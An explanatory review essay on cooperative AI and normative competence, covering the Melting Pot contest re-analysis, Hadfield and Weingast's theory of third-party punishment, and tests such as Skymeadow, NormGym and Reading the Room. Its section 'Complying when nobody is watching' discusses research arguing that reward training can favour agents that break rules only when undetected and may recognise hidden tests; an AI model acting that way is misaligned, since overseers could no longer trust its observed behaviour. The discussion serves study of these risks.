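The organizers had tagged each of the 51 scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always appeared in the same scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning, so no analysis could tell them apart. After removing these duplicates, the researchers kept only the tags that were associated with lower scores, because a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, being a visitor, and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

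Their model gives each entry an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for each of the seven demands, and one base chance ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each demand:

- θⱼ if demand j is present
- ρ if demand j is absent

Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. A Bayesian procedure then finds which values of θ and ρ are plausible given the entry's actual scores, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

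Two entries illustrate the estimates. The first is from the winning team and the second from a lower-ranked team, labelled team 4. The last two columns come from multiplying the seven factors.

| Entry | Base chance ρ | Reciprocity θ | Expected score with no demands | Expected score if only reciprocity is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

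The winner's expected score halves when a scenario requires reciprocity, while the other entry's barely changes. The small difference in base chance matters because the model applies it up to seven times.

Tešić and colleagues found that high scorers had higher base chances, meaning that they did best where there was no prosocial demand. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The researchers think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability. They suspect this of some trained entries as well as the hand-written ones.

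The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Several tags appear in only a handful of scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are imprecise, and for some entries the model predicted scores too poorly to be worth interpreting. A high base chance may also just reflect general competence, such as finding the shortest path to an apple. The model also doesn't account for which of the four games a scenario belongs to, a serious omission because the winner wrote different rules for each game and did far better in some than in others. Apparently weak reciprocity could partly be the result of weak rules for one game.

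Still, the re-analysis agrees with the videos and the background agents' low returns, neither of which depends on the tags.

### Was the contest a success?

In the abstract of their report, Trivedi and colleagues call the contest a success because it advanced the field towards more cooperative agents, drew in a diverse range of people, and showed how to improve the evaluation of cooperation. The third claim is the best supported, largely because the organizers published the evidence against their own ranking. The turnout supports the second. The first rests on the entries that beat the baselines on focal return. The best of these won by using passwords and hunting rules, so its score is poor evidence of progress in cooperation with strangers. Some of the trained entries may have made such progress, but the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which.

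### Where Melting Pot stands now

In 2024, Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot unsolved, with much room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) have since built a language-model agent, described in *Hypothetical Minds*, that writes down guesses about the other players' strategies and keeps those that correctly predict their behaviour. It significantly outperformed earlier language-model agents and trained baselines in a range of Melting Pot games, including mixed-motive ones.

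The most impressive scores in Clean Up come from *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), in which one language model wrote programs for a ten-player version of the game while a second, Claude Opus 4.6, improved the first one's instructions and tools. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the group's total reward per step rose from 1.93 to 3.20. When the target was instead the reward of the worst-off player, the programs had the players take turns cleaning, and the total fell by only 1%. But a single program controlled all ten players and could see the whole map, so no player had to cooperate with a stranger. As Gallego points out, this setup turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem.

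Research on cooperating with unfamiliar partners continues on a smaller scale. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) presents a method that outperformed the others tested in a two-player mining game from Melting Pot, but the players there share a goal.

None of these results amounts to solving the suite, and even recent models fail at a harder version of two of its games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Leibo co-authored, extends Clean Up and an orchard game called Commons Harvest. Agents can learn Melting Pot's physical rules during training, but in the new versions the rules are hidden and change every episode, so agents must work them out while dealing with each other. In the new Clean Up, for example, players have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible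 sets of rules.

The researchers tested eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly in teams of five copies of the same model. Each team played five rounds under the same rules and could keep notes between rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. Learning the rules often raised scores but didn't reliably sustain cooperation. In Clean Up, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and in the orchard every team eventually ate the last apple. The sample is small, with three episodes per model in each game.

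Guo and colleagues also put five different models together, which is closer to the original idea of meeting strangers. In Clean Up, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone, though this lowered its own score. In the orchard, one cooperative agent was not enough, because the others could eat whatever it left.

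## Norms and institutions for AI agents: the theory and its tests

One cooperative agent couldn't save the orchard through its own restraint. Human groups in that position usually also criticise, avoid or expel people who take too much. In several projects since 2024, Trivedi has studied whether AI agents can take part in this by learning what a group punishes and helping to punish it.

### Why punishment needs coordination

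The theory behind this work comes from Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In *What is Law?* (2012), they modelled a society in which no central authority enforces the rules, as in medieval Iceland or Gold Rush California. They showed that its members can still deter wrongdoing if they punish it collectively. This is called third-party punishment because people other than the victims penalise the wrongdoer, perhaps only by complaining or refusing to trade.

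In the four-player game with the common pot, a player who holds back while the others contribute ends with 25 instead of 20. If each of the other three then reduces the free-rider's total by 2, the free-rider ends with 19, which is less than the 20 from contributing. If only two of them do so, the free-rider ends with 21 and is still better off holding back.

No player can deter free-riding alone, so punishing is wasted effort unless enough others join in. The cooperation problem has become a coordination problem, in which the players need to agree on what to punish. Suppose someone contributes 5 out of 10 and gains 2.5 by keeping the rest. It takes two players punishing to deter this. If one player finds half a contribution unacceptable and the other two think it's fair, people will go on contributing half.

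A classification institution tells a group which behaviour is punishable. It can be informal, such as drivers' shared understanding that they should let others merge, or formal, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court. Informal agreement works less well as a group grows and its members disagree about new cases. According to the theory, people will coordinate on a formal institution only if it has certain "legal attributes". In their tutorial, Hadfield and colleagues list stability, generality, clarity, neutral reasoning and an open process among them. Legal philosophers usually value these attributes as parts of justice, but in this theory they matter because they help keep the social order stable.

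The theory offers a less certain explanation of why people punish others when doing so leaves them worse off. People may like punishing, or groups may punish those who fail to punish. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people also punish to show they still support a social order they want to keep.

### The case for agents that read norms

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell apply this theory to AI agents. They start from the premise that nobody can specify in advance everything an agent should do. For example, a retailer might tell an agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability. Those instructions don't cover what to do about a supplier accused on social media of not paying taxes, one that a lower court has found guilty of it, or one that offers to file a false report against the retailer's competitor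 in return for a contract.

People fill the gaps in their contracts by appealing to norms and laws. Norms and laws have gaps too, so communities need institutions to interpret them. The authors think that written principles and surveys of people's preferences are worth pursuing as ways to align AI, but that both produce another incomplete list. An incomplete list can also do harm, because a system that optimizes it may take resources away from whatever the list leaves out.

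They conclude that agents need normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust. An agent has to do this while it acts, because no one can program future norms into it.

The formal version treats the agent as a newcomer who doesn't know which community it has entered. It is uncertain about the classification C of permitted and forbidden actions, how others respond to violations (σ), and the joint policy π* that everyone follows. It starts with probabilities over the possibilities and updates them as it observes. An agent is ε-competent if, across a range of communities, it performs at most ε worse than an agent that knew the norms from the start. The authors note that ε cannot be zero if agents can discover a rule only by violating it and being punished.

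They also want agents to help enforce norms. Businesses stay honest in large part because other businesses refuse to deal with cheats. If AI agents take over those dealings and consider only price and quality, everyone, including humans, can cheat with less risk of losing business.

The first half of this argument is convincing. The second half identifies a real danger, but the remedy is also dangerous. When thousands of people decide separately whether to shun a supplier, some of their mistakes cancel out, but if thousands of retailers use the same model, one wrong judgement about an accused supplier becomes a boycott. The paper opposes having agents press political views on trading partners, but a boycott can ruin a supplier without being political.

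### Institutions that machines can consult

Even a competent agent would struggle with the supplier cases, because the community itself may not have decided them. The essay therefore proposes institutions that agents can consult at their own speed. Three are adaptations of existing ones:

- Certificate authorities now vouch for the identity of websites. They could also certify that an agent meets a standard of behaviour, and withdraw the certificate if it stops doing so.
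- Reputation networks, such as the ratings on shopping platforms, could connect an agent's identity to its record, so that others can refuse to deal with it.
- Hash registries store digital fingerprints of known child abuse images so that platforms can detect and remove them. Similar registries could tell a tutoring agent which materials parents and teachers have approved.

The fourth proposal, a Model Specification Institution, is new. It would convene citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries to write and update a document on acceptable behaviour. It would also publish examples and reward models for training, and answer agents' questions in real time. Difficult questions could go to a human jury, or to a system that predicts the jury's verdict and is regularly checked against real verdicts. Democratic procedures, rather than AI developers, would determine who takes part. A retailers'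 association could set one up to commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure over suppliers. A state could run one that tells agents whether a court order is valid.

This helps give AI agents identities and track records, the remedy that criticism of "solipsistic" AI seemed to suggest. It also reduces what an agent has to work out for itself. But if several institutions offer answers, the agent still has to find out which one its community follows.

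### Chieftains and altars

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, including Trivedi and Gillian Hadfield, tested this ability in *Normative Modules* (2024), using a simulated farming village called Skymeadow. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit the villagers should harvest. A newcomer running on GPT-4 must watch what the villagers pick and criticise to work out whom they obey. One villager, for example, scolds another for "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance".

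The normative module gives each chieftain a weight. For each possible action, the agent predicts whether the community would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. It then updates the weights with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, a standard method for learning which of several advisers to trust. The algorithm reduces an adviser's weight each time the adviser is wrong. If it halves the weight, a chieftain who has misjudged the community three times has an eighth of the weight of one who has always been right.

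In the first experiment, all the villagers ignored the only chieftain. The newcomer still often picked the chieftain's apples when only one villager was present, but almost entirely stopped when there were five. The same GPT-4 agent without the module kept picking many apples even though the villagers criticised it for doing so.

The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers all obeyed the same one. The agent with the module followed the right chieftain in at least 90% of its harvests in every condition. The agent without the module often failed to settle on the right crop, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

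The village was easy to learn in because the villagers followed a script, never disagreed, and could name the chieftain at issue in their criticism. The researchers ran three trials per condition. They told the agent that the community does better if everyone harvests the same crop, but they did not model any such payoff, so there was no group welfare to measure. The results therefore support the claim that the module helps an agent fit in, but not the paper's further claim that it improves the group's welfare.

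*Altared Environments*, a 2024 workshop paper, does measure it, with 16 reinforcement learning agents in a version of Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game from the Melting Pot contest. As in the contest, the group does best if it settles on one colour, but planting earns nothing. Agents carry the colour they last planted and may lose it after eating, so others can see who is free-riding. Any agent can zap another, which costs the victim 10. The researchers compared three conditions:

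| Condition | What the zapper gets | What agents can see |
|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | nothing | no rule |
| Hidden rule | +10 for zapping a non-red agent, −10 for zapping a red one | no rule |
| Altar | the same as with the hidden rule | a patch in the centre that shows red |

The altar group earned the most from berries, net of the penalties its members suffered. Both groups with a rule reached over 95% red berries, while the free-sanctioning group never settled on a colour. After that, agents with the hidden rule gradually stopped punishing, and some went back to free-riding or planting other colours, while agents with the altar punished free-riders more and more often.

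It's unclear why the altar helped. It always showed red, so an agent could have learned to zap anyone who wasn't red without ever looking at it. To show that agents read the altar, the researchers would have to change its colour and see whether the punishments change too. They name changing norms as future work. The environment also rewarded agents for punishing correctly, so it leaves out the hardest part of the theory, which is why anyone would punish others when doing so leaves them worse off.

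### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest was a larger test that adapted the Melting Pot protocol for language models. It replaced the grid worlds with stories narrated by a language model acting as game master. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024), the skills it tested included promise-keeping, compromise and sanctioning. In four of the worlds, friends had to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

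Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score in a scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organizers called the rational agent.

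Before the contest began, the organizers labelled the skills that each world required. Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the skill that third-party punishment requires.

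These figures are very weak evidence about the models of 2026. To keep the contest fair and cheap, every agent had to run on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters that sometimes failed to produce relevant text. Teams could change only the code around it, so the scores partly measure how well that code made up for a weak model. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the development phase, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios.

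### Tests on newer models

Two studies from the autumn of 2026, both co-authored by Gillian Hadfield, test normative competence more directly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or other public place whose occupants follow an unstated rule, such as leaving only by a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. A red X briefly marks anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to act on its best guess about the rule in new situations, without learning anything further. It succeeds if it completes its own task without a single violation.

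The models tested included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model succeeded in 55.3% of cases. Models sometimes corrected themselves after a red X, but they learned little from seeing others get one. This is close to the situation in which the essay's ε cannot be zero, because an agent that learns mainly from its own punishments has to break a rule before it learns to follow it. Extra training helped somewhat, but barely improved learning from other people's behaviour.

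In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether a newcomer could learn the rule of a group of language models discussing exam questions. The group shares its reasoning only with those who follow its rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because", and answers anyone else with "No response." A newcomer that only remembered earlier discussions largely failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Adding a normative module helped a lot, though the size of the improvement depended on the kind of rule and the model behind the module.

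The researchers then gave the other members some harmless habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these along with the rule, and the better a newcomer followed the rule, the more habits it copied. Penalties for needless copying didn't stop this. Children also copy pointless actions, but according to Wynn and colleagues, children do this because they think the actions are norms, and they copy less when copying has drawbacks. The models seemed to imitate without distinguishing what mattered to the group.

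This casts some doubt on the results from Skymeadow, where there were no irrelevant habits to copy. But both new tests use rules that no model could have learned beforehand. A model placed in a real office would already have learned a lot about offices, so it would probably do better there than in a café with zigzag queues.

Arbitrary rules also matter outside the laboratory. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2019 simulation in which groups with more "silly rules", meaning rules with no material benefit, coped better with newcomers who might not help enforce the rules. A likely reason is that trivial rules offer frequent, low-stakes chances to see whether people still punish violations.

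### Complying when nobody is watching

An agent that knows exactly what a group punishes may still break the group's rules when it can avoid punishment. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn argue in *Norms at a Price* (2026) that current training cannot rule this out. They developed the argument with two more co-authors in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026). The argument applies to any agent that learns norms from sanctions, though neither paper is a reply to Trivedi.

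Training by reward can express a prohibition only as a penalty for violating it, and it applies the penalty only when it detects a violation. It therefore penalizes neither an agent that always complies nor one that complies only when a violation would be detected. If some tasks can be completed only by an undetected violation, the second agent receives more reward, and training favours it.

In the four-player game, penalties can fail to deter free-riding either because peers don't always notice it or because the gain is too large. If three peers each impose a penalty of 2, the total of 6 deters a gain of 5 as long as they always notice. If they notice with probability p, the expected penalty is 6p, and free-riding is worthwhile whenever p is below 5/6. If the stakes double, so that each player has 20, the gain rises to 10 and a penalty of 6 is too small to deter free-riding, even if the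 peers always notice.

Hadfield and Weingast's model is consistent with this, since it assumes self-interested members who comply to avoid punishment. People who cheat in secret still risk losing their job or friends later, but Baum and colleagues argue that a trained policy has no lasting interests that a sanction could damage, because it loses nothing when it is retrained or replaced. Normative competence could make matters worse. The essay calls for agents that can predict how likely punishment is, and an agent needs the same skill to decide when it can safely break a rule.

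Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell recognize this problem and draw on Adam Smith. Smith thought that a moral person imagines how an impartial spectator would judge an action, and so avoids deserving blame as well as receiving it. They therefore distinguish competence from normative compliance, which means following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They measure compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those in the group's equilibrium, whether or not anyone punishes them.

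This is the right goal, but the definition doesn't provide a way to achieve it. Calculating sanction regret requires counting the violations that nobody noticed. Hidden tests help only if the agent can't tell them from real situations, and a good result may just mean that the agent recognized the test.

The objection is weaker as a forecast of what agents will do. Baum and colleagues don't claim that every trained model complies only conditionally. How strongly training pushes models in that direction depends on how often it rewards undetected violations, which is an empirical question. They also concede that training on texts that explain norms attaches no penalty to violations, though such training also provides no evidence about unobserved behaviour.

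Baum and colleagues propose making some violations impossible. Software around the agent can block access to a file or hold back a message to an unauthorized recipient, whatever the agent's goals. This works for rules that people can state in advance. They accept that it won't work for the norms the essay is about, which need interpretation, such as those against misleading people with true statements. Blocking the worst violations is therefore compatible with training agents to interpret the remaining norms.

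Baum and colleagues also suggest controlling AI agents as societies control corporations, through licensing and independent compliance departments. The essay's certificates and reputation records could work this way, because a company that loses customers over its agent's conduct has lasting interests even if the agent has none. They would still depend on someone noticing that conduct.

### When the norms are bad

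Three peers who each impose a penalty of 2 can deter any act worth less than 6 to the person considering it, whether that act is free-riding or befriending an outcast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, made this point in the title of their 1992 article, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups."

Hadfield and colleagues give an example from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who use only dark feathers on their arrows. One man, who had lost contact with his group in a raid and wandered alone for years, uses bright feathers and eats animals that the others consider taboo. His neighbours despise him for it, and a newcomer with perfect normative competence would learn to mock his arrows.

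The agent in Skymeadow has the same limitation. It learns whom the villagers obey, so it would follow a cruel chieftain as readily as a kind one if the villagers punished disobedience. Sarkar and colleagues also warn that agents that learn about institutions may learn to manipulate them for antisocial purposes.

According to the essay, agents should support democratic orders in particular, where institutions respect the equal worth of all members and members can change those institutions. Higher institutions can overrule local ones. In the United States, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not abuse children. An agent that knows which institution has the final say could refuse to enforce a local norm that violates the law.

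Relying on a higher institution works when it is better than the local one. In a town where law and custom both enforced racial segregation, an agent that read the norms correctly would have turned Black customers away and stopped buying from businesses that served them. Smith's impartial spectator doesn't clearly help, because in the essay's account the spectator judges by the community's standards.

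Segregation ended partly because people broke its rules openly and accepted the punishment. The essay's proposal leaves some room for such protest, since agents would distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an ordinary failure to follow it. But the proposal is mainly about recognizing these challenges, and it doesn't cover when agents should stop punishing the people who make them.
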